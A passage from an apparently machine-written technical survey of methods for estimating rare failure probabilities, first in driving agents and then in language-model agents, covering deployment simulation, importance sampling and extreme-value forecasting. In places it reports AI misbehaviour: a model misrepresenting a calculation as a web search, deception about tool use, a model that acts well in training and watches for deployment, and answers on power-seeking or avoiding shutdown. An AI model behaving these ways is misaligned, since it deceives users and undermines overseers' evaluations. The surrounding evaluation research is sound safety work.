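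Warping helped most on the hard problems. Adding gradients alone reduced the Mountain Car error from 0.54 to 0.39, and warping reduced it to 0.09.

Neural bridge sampling also suits parallel computing better than splitting does. In Sinha and colleagues' test on the racing game, splitting discarded 10 percent of its runs per round, so it moved only about 80 or 90 copies at a time and needed more than 1,000 successive moves. Each racing simulation takes up to a minute, so those moves would take about 17 hours however many machines were available. Neural bridge sampling moves all 1,000 samples at once and, with enough machines, would finish in under two hours.

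### How a whole kind of failure disappears

Poor mixing usually produces scattered estimates. It is more dangerous when the estimates all miss the same failures and therefore agree.

Suppose $X$ is a standard normal variable and the agent fails when $X$ is above 5 or below $-4$. Failures below $-4$ have a probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$, about 110 times that of failures above 5. Let the score be $5-x$ when $x$ is above $-3.5$ and $10(x+4)$ otherwise, so that it is below the threshold of 0 exactly when the agent fails. The score falls steadily as $x$ increases toward the rarer failures, but as $x$ decreases toward the more common ones, the score rises until $x$ reaches $-3.5$ and only then falls.

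If splitting starts with 1,000 runs and keeps half of them each round, there is a 79 percent chance that no starting run is below $-3.5$. In that case the first round discards everything below zero, and copies on the positive side can't cross the gap in small moves because every setting in between scores above the level. Splitting then proceeds smoothly to the failures above 5 and gives an estimate of about $2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is 110 times too low.

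In the other 21 percent of cases, at least one starting run lies below $-3.5$, and the estimates average about $1.5\times10^{-4}$, nearly five times too high. The errors balance over many repetitions, so the average is correct, but a tester who uses the method only once has about a four in five chance of getting the low answer.

Repeating the method helps only if there are enough repetitions. Ten repetitions with 1,000 starting runs each will all miss the larger region 10 percent of the time. If the score gave warning in only one ordinary run in 100,000, all ten would miss the region 90 percent of the time, and their estimates would agree closely. The seven OpenPilot repetitions began with 3,150 runs in total. If milder versions of a type of failure occur in one run in 10,000, there is a 73 percent chance that none of those starting runs would contain one. Norden and colleagues could check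 their result against 160,000 ordinary runs, but checking the result for rarer failures would take too many ordinary runs.

*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports the same behaviour on a two-parameter function that earlier researchers built to expose it. A region that looked unimportant at mild levels contributed most of the failure probability at the final level. The estimates from a hundred runs of subset simulation clustered around two values, depending on whether the samples had reached that region. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) notes that structures with several ways to fail commonly have separate failure regions like these. A driving agent that fails in low sun and in heavy rain probably has them too.

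### When the score points down the wrong path

The experiments in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* show how much the choice of score can matter even when the method's estimates are provably correct on average. A particle moves at random between two valleys connected by two paths, and the task is to estimate the probability that it reaches the far valley before returning to the near one. In the hardest version for which the paper reports full results, this probability is about $6\times10^{-11}$, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from the upper path.

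When the score was a particle's distance from its starting valley, with 100 particles per repetition, about half of the successful repetitions used only the upper path and half only the lower. When the score was the particle's horizontal position instead, 99 percent of the successful repetitions used only the lower path, even though this score seems just as sensible because the far valley lies directly to the right.

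About one successful repetition in 2,500 used only the upper path, and its estimate was typically thousands of times larger than the other repetitions' estimates. These few repetitions accounted for most of the average. In six million repetitions, leaving out the 1,000 largest estimates lowered the average from $6.5\times10^{-11}$ to $1.0\times10^{-11}$. A tester who ran 100 repetitions would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing no upper-path repetition, and would usually report less than a third of the true probability. The variance calculated from those 100 estimates would be far too small, a problem specialists call apparent bias.

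The worse score even looked more reliable, because its repetitions reached the far valley 92 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the better score. A search's success rate therefore doesn't show whether it has found all the ways to succeed.

A tester who records each particle's ancestors can see when a thousand failures are variations on a few starting runs. In one smaller repetition with the horizontal score, all 20 final particles descended from two of the original ones. But a large number of ancestors doesn't rule out a missed region, since all of them may have started on the same side.

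Larger moves let copies jump between regions, but they are rejected more often because most distant settings score above the level. *Niching Subset Simulation* points out that nobody can know the right move size for a black box in advance. Neural bridge sampling also has difficulty reaching other regions, because its gradients lead downhill from the existing samples and its flows learn the shape of the regions those samples occupy.

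More starting runs always help, and trying several scores may too. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) criticises the basic idea of extrapolating from mild failures to severe ones. It accepts that enough samples will give a good estimate for any particular problem, but argues that for any number of samples, someone can construct a problem that needs more.

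## Applying the estimate to language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, the environment parameters $X$ include everything the model receives during a run: its instructions, the user's messages, the files it opens and its tools' responses. They also include the random draws that select each word of its output. The base distribution $P_0$ is the mix of requests and surroundings that the agent encounters in ordinary use. The safety score $f$ usually comes from a grader, often another language model, that labels each run as a failure or not. The score then takes only two values, with the threshold $\gamma$ between them.

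### Random situations and random outputs

Let $E$ be the situation and $U$ the random draws behind the output. Let $r(e)$ again be the probability, over $U$, that the agent fails in situation $e$, so that $p = \mathbb{E}[r(E)]$. Two agents can have the same $p$ for different reasons. Suppose agent A fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in every situation, while agent B always fails in one situation in 10,000 and never in the others. If someone sends the same request 1,000 times, agent A has a 9.5 percent chance of failing at least once. Agent B's chance is still 1 in 10,000, because its outcome is the same each time the request is repeated.

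A tester who draws $n$ situations and $m$ outputs in each gets an estimate of $p$ with variance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r(E))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(E)(1-r(E))]}{nm}.$$

For a fixed total of $nm$ runs, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when $m = 1$, so the tester should use a new situation for every run if new situations take no extra effort to produce. Drawing many outputs in one situation makes sense when situations are scarce or when the tester wants to know $r(e)$ itself. Most studies of rare failures in language models focus on either situations or outputs, and the probabilities from the two kinds of study are not interchangeable.

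### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take their situations from real use. They work at OpenAI, where past conversations with ChatGPT supply a sample of $P_0$ that nobody has to invent. To predict how a new model will behave, they go through five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
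2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and report the share of responses it flags as the predicted rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The test of this method, called Deployment Simulation, used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from users who allow their data to be used this way, with identifying information removed. The sample excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so this $P_0$ describes only part of the traffic. The test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

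The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test, because Williams and colleagues froze them before looking at the real rates. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 predictions used a software improvement that came after the model's release, so they were not quite pre-release predictions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical prediction is about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the step as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and real use had 35.2.

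Williams and colleagues found the main cause of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The situations in that test are right, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulator. Replaying older conversations with GPT-5.4 shows how much the change in situations matters. The largest errors came mostly from the simulator, and without the simulator's contribution the worst error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the simulation generated responses through different software from the real product, a difference they have since corrected.

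Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of changes in misbehaviour rates more often than OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the existing tests in 7.

A simpler method is to assume that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know before release which cases these will be. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method predicts whether rates will rise or fall than that its exact estimates are more accurate than the previous model's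 rates.

Comparing predicted and real rates also can't expose errors in the grader, because the same grader produces both. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, and the grader catches it every time but also flags one harmless response in 10,000. It will flag about 11 responses per 100,000 both in simulation and in real use, so the two rates will match even though both are about 11 times the true failure rate.

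Deployment Simulation is naive Monte Carlo with realistic situations, so rare failures are still just as hard to count. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, that rate would mean 5,000 failures daily. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample the riskier conversations and correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

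Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less often were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is modest, but the conversations were with much older models.

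### Simulating the tools

Testing an agent that edits files or searches a company's network requires something to respond to its actions. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead let another language model produce the tools' responses.

This was tried on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees who had used GPT-5.4. The model that simulated responses to the new agent's commands could read the original session, so it could return the original response whenever the agent issued the same command. It could also execute many commands for real in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It had a database of past commands and responses as examples of typical responses, and read-only access to network services.

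To test realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. The simulations also closely resemble real use by other measures. In the ChatGPT study, for example, a detector classed 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests.

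As with driving simulators, realism in typical runs is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces rare failures. For example, an agent may fail after an unusual error message that the simulating model never produces.

A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and compare misbehaviour rates. OpenAI describes the replayed rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The copied session helps most in this test, because the same model tends to issue the same commands, and helps less when a new model takes a different path through the task.

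### Prompts built from random numbers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) constructs a distribution over prompts instead of sampling prompts from real use. Its method, RareTrap, starts by drawing 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. RareTrap then replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. This construction does not ensure that neighbouring tokens form a sentence.

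Because $X$ is now a list of normal variables, subset simulation applies directly. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often a model responds to such a prompt with at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of compute. They used response length to guide the search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, and the estimated probability was $3.35\times10^{-4}$. This took 3,700 runs. Naive Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would produce about one failure on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimated probability was 0.013.

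These probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimate was 0.545 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.0093 when a small Qwen model did, a factor of nearly 60. Each surrogate defines a different $P_0$, so the two estimates are of different probabilities, and Eshra and colleagues don't regard the gap as an error.

The paper says its results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. People don't write prompts by picking the tokens nearest to random points. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an implausibly high rate for ordinary users. A fixed surrogate does provide a common test for comparing models. With the small Qwen surrogate, the estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.0013 to 1.

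Eshra and colleagues checked four of their settings against naive Monte Carlo, and the averages agreed. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they acknowledge that their program doesn't handle tied scores. Ties can bias splitting methods, and they are likely here because different random numbers can produce the same prompt.

### Rare outputs in a fixed situation

If the situation is fixed and only the output varies, the task is to estimate $r(e)$ for one prompt. Importance sampling then requires a proposal that generates text, and Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the copy's weights (the numbers set during training) until it often produces the rare event, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

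For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, the importance weight is

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p_0(y_\ell \mid y_{1:\ell-1})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{1:\ell-1})},$$

where $p_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model assign to each token, given the tokens before it. Both models report these probabilities, so a computer can calculate the weight exactly.

Let $h$ be the share of the altered model's outputs that contain the event, and let $D$ be the relative variance of the weights among those outputs. Yang and colleagues show that the relative variance per run is

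$$\frac{1-h}{h} + \frac{D}{h}.$$

With $h = 0.5$ and $D = 1$, this is 3, so reducing the error to 10 percent takes 300 runs. If the altered model produces the event 99 percent of the time but nearly always in the same few ways, $D$ might be 100, and reaching the same error takes about 10,000 runs. The alteration therefore has to make every version of the event more likely by a similar factor.

Training is meant to balance the two terms. In each of 300 rounds, the program draws 128 outputs from the current altered model and adjusts that model's parameters to increase a search signal minus a penalty. The signal measures how close the outputs are to the event, and the penalty measures how far the altered model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. Like other checks on those weights, this feedback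 can't reveal versions of the event that haven't yet appeared in any output, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The method was tested on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a given token in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events matter little, but their probabilities can be calculated even when they are as low as $10^{-9}$. At every step, the model computes the probability that the given token comes next. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary outputs, until the token first appears, gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears in them.

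The target was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of attempts. Naive Monte Carlo needs about $3/p$ runs to meet this target, by the same calculation as the zero-failure bound. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token outputs of GPT-2 Small, that was about 92 million runs on average, compared with about 1,100 for the trained proposal. Training used another 38,400 outputs. Counting all computation, the method was about 950 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, and the gain stayed above 800 times for every output length and accuracy target shown for events this rare.

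The estimates are still rough. With 128 outputs per estimate after training, 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, where that factor is an average over 60 events rarer than $10^{-7}$. An estimate of $10^{-8}$ is therefore compatible with a true probability from about $7\times10^{-10}$ to $1.5\times10^{-7}$. That is precise enough to distinguish one failure in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar versions of an agent.

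For common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. For one event, which required three given words in a given order and had a probability of 0.0026, the method used about 60 times as much computing as naive Monte Carlo. For events of this type, the method began to use less computing than naive Monte Carlo at a probability somewhere between $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. When the three words could appear in any order, the gain was never more than a factor of 11, because the altered model had to cover more versions of the event.

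Yang and colleagues also tried an alternative by Dorman and others, which explores possible outputs with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately common events but never produced an event rarer than about $10^{-5}$. Reaching separate kinds of failure seems to be as hard with small changes to a text as with small changes to a driving scenario.

### How much the wording of a request matters

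Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also use an altered model as a proposal in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, but their events are real safety failures. They estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to each of 313 requests it should refuse. Across five small models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary outputs but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs.

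Testing one output per request can miss much of this risk. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its most likely response. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random outputs for each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one failure.

That second figure needs some caution because each request has so many outputs. If the grader wrongly flagged just one harmless output in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to produce a failure even if the model never failed. Measuring rarer events requires a grader with a lower false-alarm rate, and Angell and colleagues accept that language-model graders make mistakes.

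Another language model then reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed to get around the tested model's safeguards, yet they often changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. In one example for Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was $1.3\times10^{-7}$ for the original request and 0.28 for the riskiest rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce failures quickly. The very low estimates are harder to check, since 10,000 outputs are too few to verify a probability of $10^{-7}$.

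So an accurate $r(e)$ for one wording gives little information about $p$. If all 26 wordings in that example were equally common and only the riskiest one ever led to failure, the average probability would be about 0.011, over 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

This also limits how much better methods for sampling outputs can help with the overall failure rate. If a tester knew $r(e)$ exactly for every situation in the sample, the relative variance per situation would still be

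$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(E)^2]}{p^2} - 1.$$

Suppose the agent fails with probability 0.1 in one situation in 10,000 and never in the others, so $p = 10^{-5}$. The relative variance is then about 10,000, and estimating $p$ with a 10 percent error requires a million situations. Naive Monte Carlo would need ten million runs for the same error. Knowing every $r(e)$ exactly therefore reduces the sample size by a factor of ten, but in practice each $r(e)$ would take many runs to estimate. If the agent had the same small $r(e)$ in every situation, one situation would be enough.

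### Estimating from the inside of the model

Importance sampling and splitting need to produce at least some failures to estimate how likely failure is. Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the probability can sometimes be estimated without producing any.

Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given string is computationally infeasible, so no search will produce the event. But we can estimate its probability without seeing it happen, because we understand how the function works. If the output behaves like 256 coin tosses, each string has a probability of about $2^{-256}$, or $10^{-77}$.

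An agent might have failures that are similarly hard to find. Wu and Hilton's most worrying case is a model that behaves well in training and looks for signs that it has been deployed. A tester could define a very broad $P_0$ that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and check whether the estimated probability of a catastrophe is above zero. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to the familiar technique of training on failures that a search has found. Training to lower an estimate based on the model's internals could also reduce failures that no search can find.

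Their experiments were much simpler. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently at random. The model always gave its most likely next token, so only the input was random. They wanted to estimate the probability that this next token was a particular one. They found the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

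Wu and Hilton tried four methods. Two are kinds of importance sampling, which search for inputs that lead to the given token. The other two use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The better activation method splits the final list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

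Suppose the event occurs when both parts of a run are extreme, and each part is extreme in one run in 10,000. Of 65,000 runs, about 6.5 will have an extreme first part and 6.5 an extreme second part, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations. Both parts will be extreme in about 43 of these, so the estimate is $10^{-8}$. This is correct if the parts are independent. If they always become extreme together, the true probability is $10^{-4}$ and the estimate is 10,000 times too low.

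Both importance-sampling methods did better than this activation method. The other activation method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the given token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. So the first results did not favour estimating from activations, at least where a search could still find failures.

That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which their measure of error can't handle. So before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

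*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the measure with one that accepts zeros and added a new activation method. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations, then uses multilevel splitting to move from typical activations to ones that produce the given token, without having to find an input that leads to those activations.

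When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate the rarest events. Someone who wants a safety margin may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but even a consistent bias on these small models may not hold elsewhere.

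Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their estimate is for the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the real one in the tail. They trace some severe underestimates to this mismatch. The same problem arises in choosing the tail of $P_0$ for a highway. The hash example avoids it because cryptographers have good reasons to treat the output as random. If a failure depends on a mechanism that is inactive in every sampled run, a distribution fitted to those runs can't reflect that mechanism. Detecting the mechanism would require analysing the weights.

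Parulekar and Liu also describe 2026 work that comes closer to this. It calculates probabilities for wide neural networks directly from their weights, without running any inputs, and can outperform naive Monte Carlo on rare events. But those networks were untrained, and their random weights make the mathematics tractable.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample of requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst request will be in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure $r(e)$ for each test request and use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the highest values.

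Let $Q(n)$ be the value that $r(e)$ exceeds for one request in $n$. Jones and colleagues find that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest one in 100 requests has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest one in 1,000 at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps give 2.67 and 1.78, so the failure probability should be at least about 0.002 for the riskiest one in 10,000 requests and 0.017 for the riskiest one in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the law to the ten highest values in the test.

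They tested this on requests for dangerous information that the model should refuse. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest value in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest ones.

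In most of these tests, $r(e)$ was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any outputs. That probability excludes every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test counted any output that contained a key word, and the forecasts remained accurate. Angell and colleagues' estimates of $r(e)$ could replace the probability of a specific sentence. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the remaining 70 percent, with good results.

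Extrapolation requires test requests to come from the same distribution as deployment requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Random rewordings show how sensitive $r(e)$ can be to phrasing, even without hostile intent. Users who adapt their requests after each refusal would change the distribution further.

### What carries over to long tasks with tools

An agent may work for hours, issue hundreds of commands and fail only because of how some of them combine. Some studies resemble this case more closely than others.

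| Study | What varies | What counts as the event | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Real conversations and coding sessions, and the outputs | A grader's label on one response | Outputs, and reasoning for some labels |
| Eshra and colleagues | Constructed prompts | Length or repetition of one response | Outputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs for one prompt | Given words, or a classifier's score | Weights |
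| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for one request | A grader's label on one response | Weights |
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of tokens | One given next token | Internal activations and gradients |
| Parulekar and Liu | Random strings of tokens | One given next token | Internal activations |
| Jones and colleagues | Requests or instructions | A specific output, a key word or a chosen answer | Output probabilities, or many outputs |

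The replayed coding sessions are the closest, since they involve real tasks and up to hundreds of commands. But each replay covers only the agent's work after the user's last message, and everything before that comes from the older model. If the new model would have installed a different program or misread a file an hour earlier, the replay starts from a situation the new model would not have reached. Using older conversations had only a modest effect in ordinary chat, but the two models have many more opportunities to diverge in a long task.

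Evaluators also have to convert the rate per response into a rate per task. If each of 200 steps fails independently with probability $10^{-5}$, about one task in 500 will contain a failure. But an agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another, or may notice and repair it, so multiplying by the number of steps can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Running whole tasks would measure the rate per task directly, but each run would take much more computation.

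In principle, importance sampling with an altered model extends with little change to agents that use tools. If the tools respond to a given command in the same way whichever model issued it, the probabilities of their responses cancel, and the weight is still a product over the agent's own tokens. Angell and colleagues give this formula for conversations with a simulated user but have not tested it.

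The main obstacle is the number of tokens, because each one adds a factor to the weight. Suppose each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.02. After 50 tokens, the length of the longest outputs that Yang and colleagues tried, the total factor is 2.7. After 1,000 tokens it is about 400 million, and after 10,000 it is about $10^{86}$. The weights would stay usable only if the altered model differed from the original at just a few decisive moments, like the critical moments in the overtaking tests. Angell and colleagues already limit the number of altered tokens by letting the original model write the rest of each output.

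Yang and colleagues' gains stayed large up to 50 tokens, but this is weak evidence about runs hundreds of times longer. The results were also generally worse on the larger of the two models. The methods that use activations are even further from being usable on agents. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, and that anyone worried about a single token could filter it out.

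The forecasts by Jones and colleagues require only a value of $r(e)$ for each situation, so they could apply to tasks of any length. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that choosing an answer is not the same as taking the action. For a real task, estimating each $r(e)$ would require many complete runs, unless a better sampling method reduced the computation needed.

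Multilevel splitting with saved states, which López and Azarbahram use on simulated networks, suits such tasks better than it suits many driving tests, because a language model makes a new random draw at every token. If the agent works inside a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), a tester can save the whole state at a dangerous stage and restart from there. The tester still needs a score that identifies those stages, and a failure like the faulty clean-up script may occur without passing through any of them.
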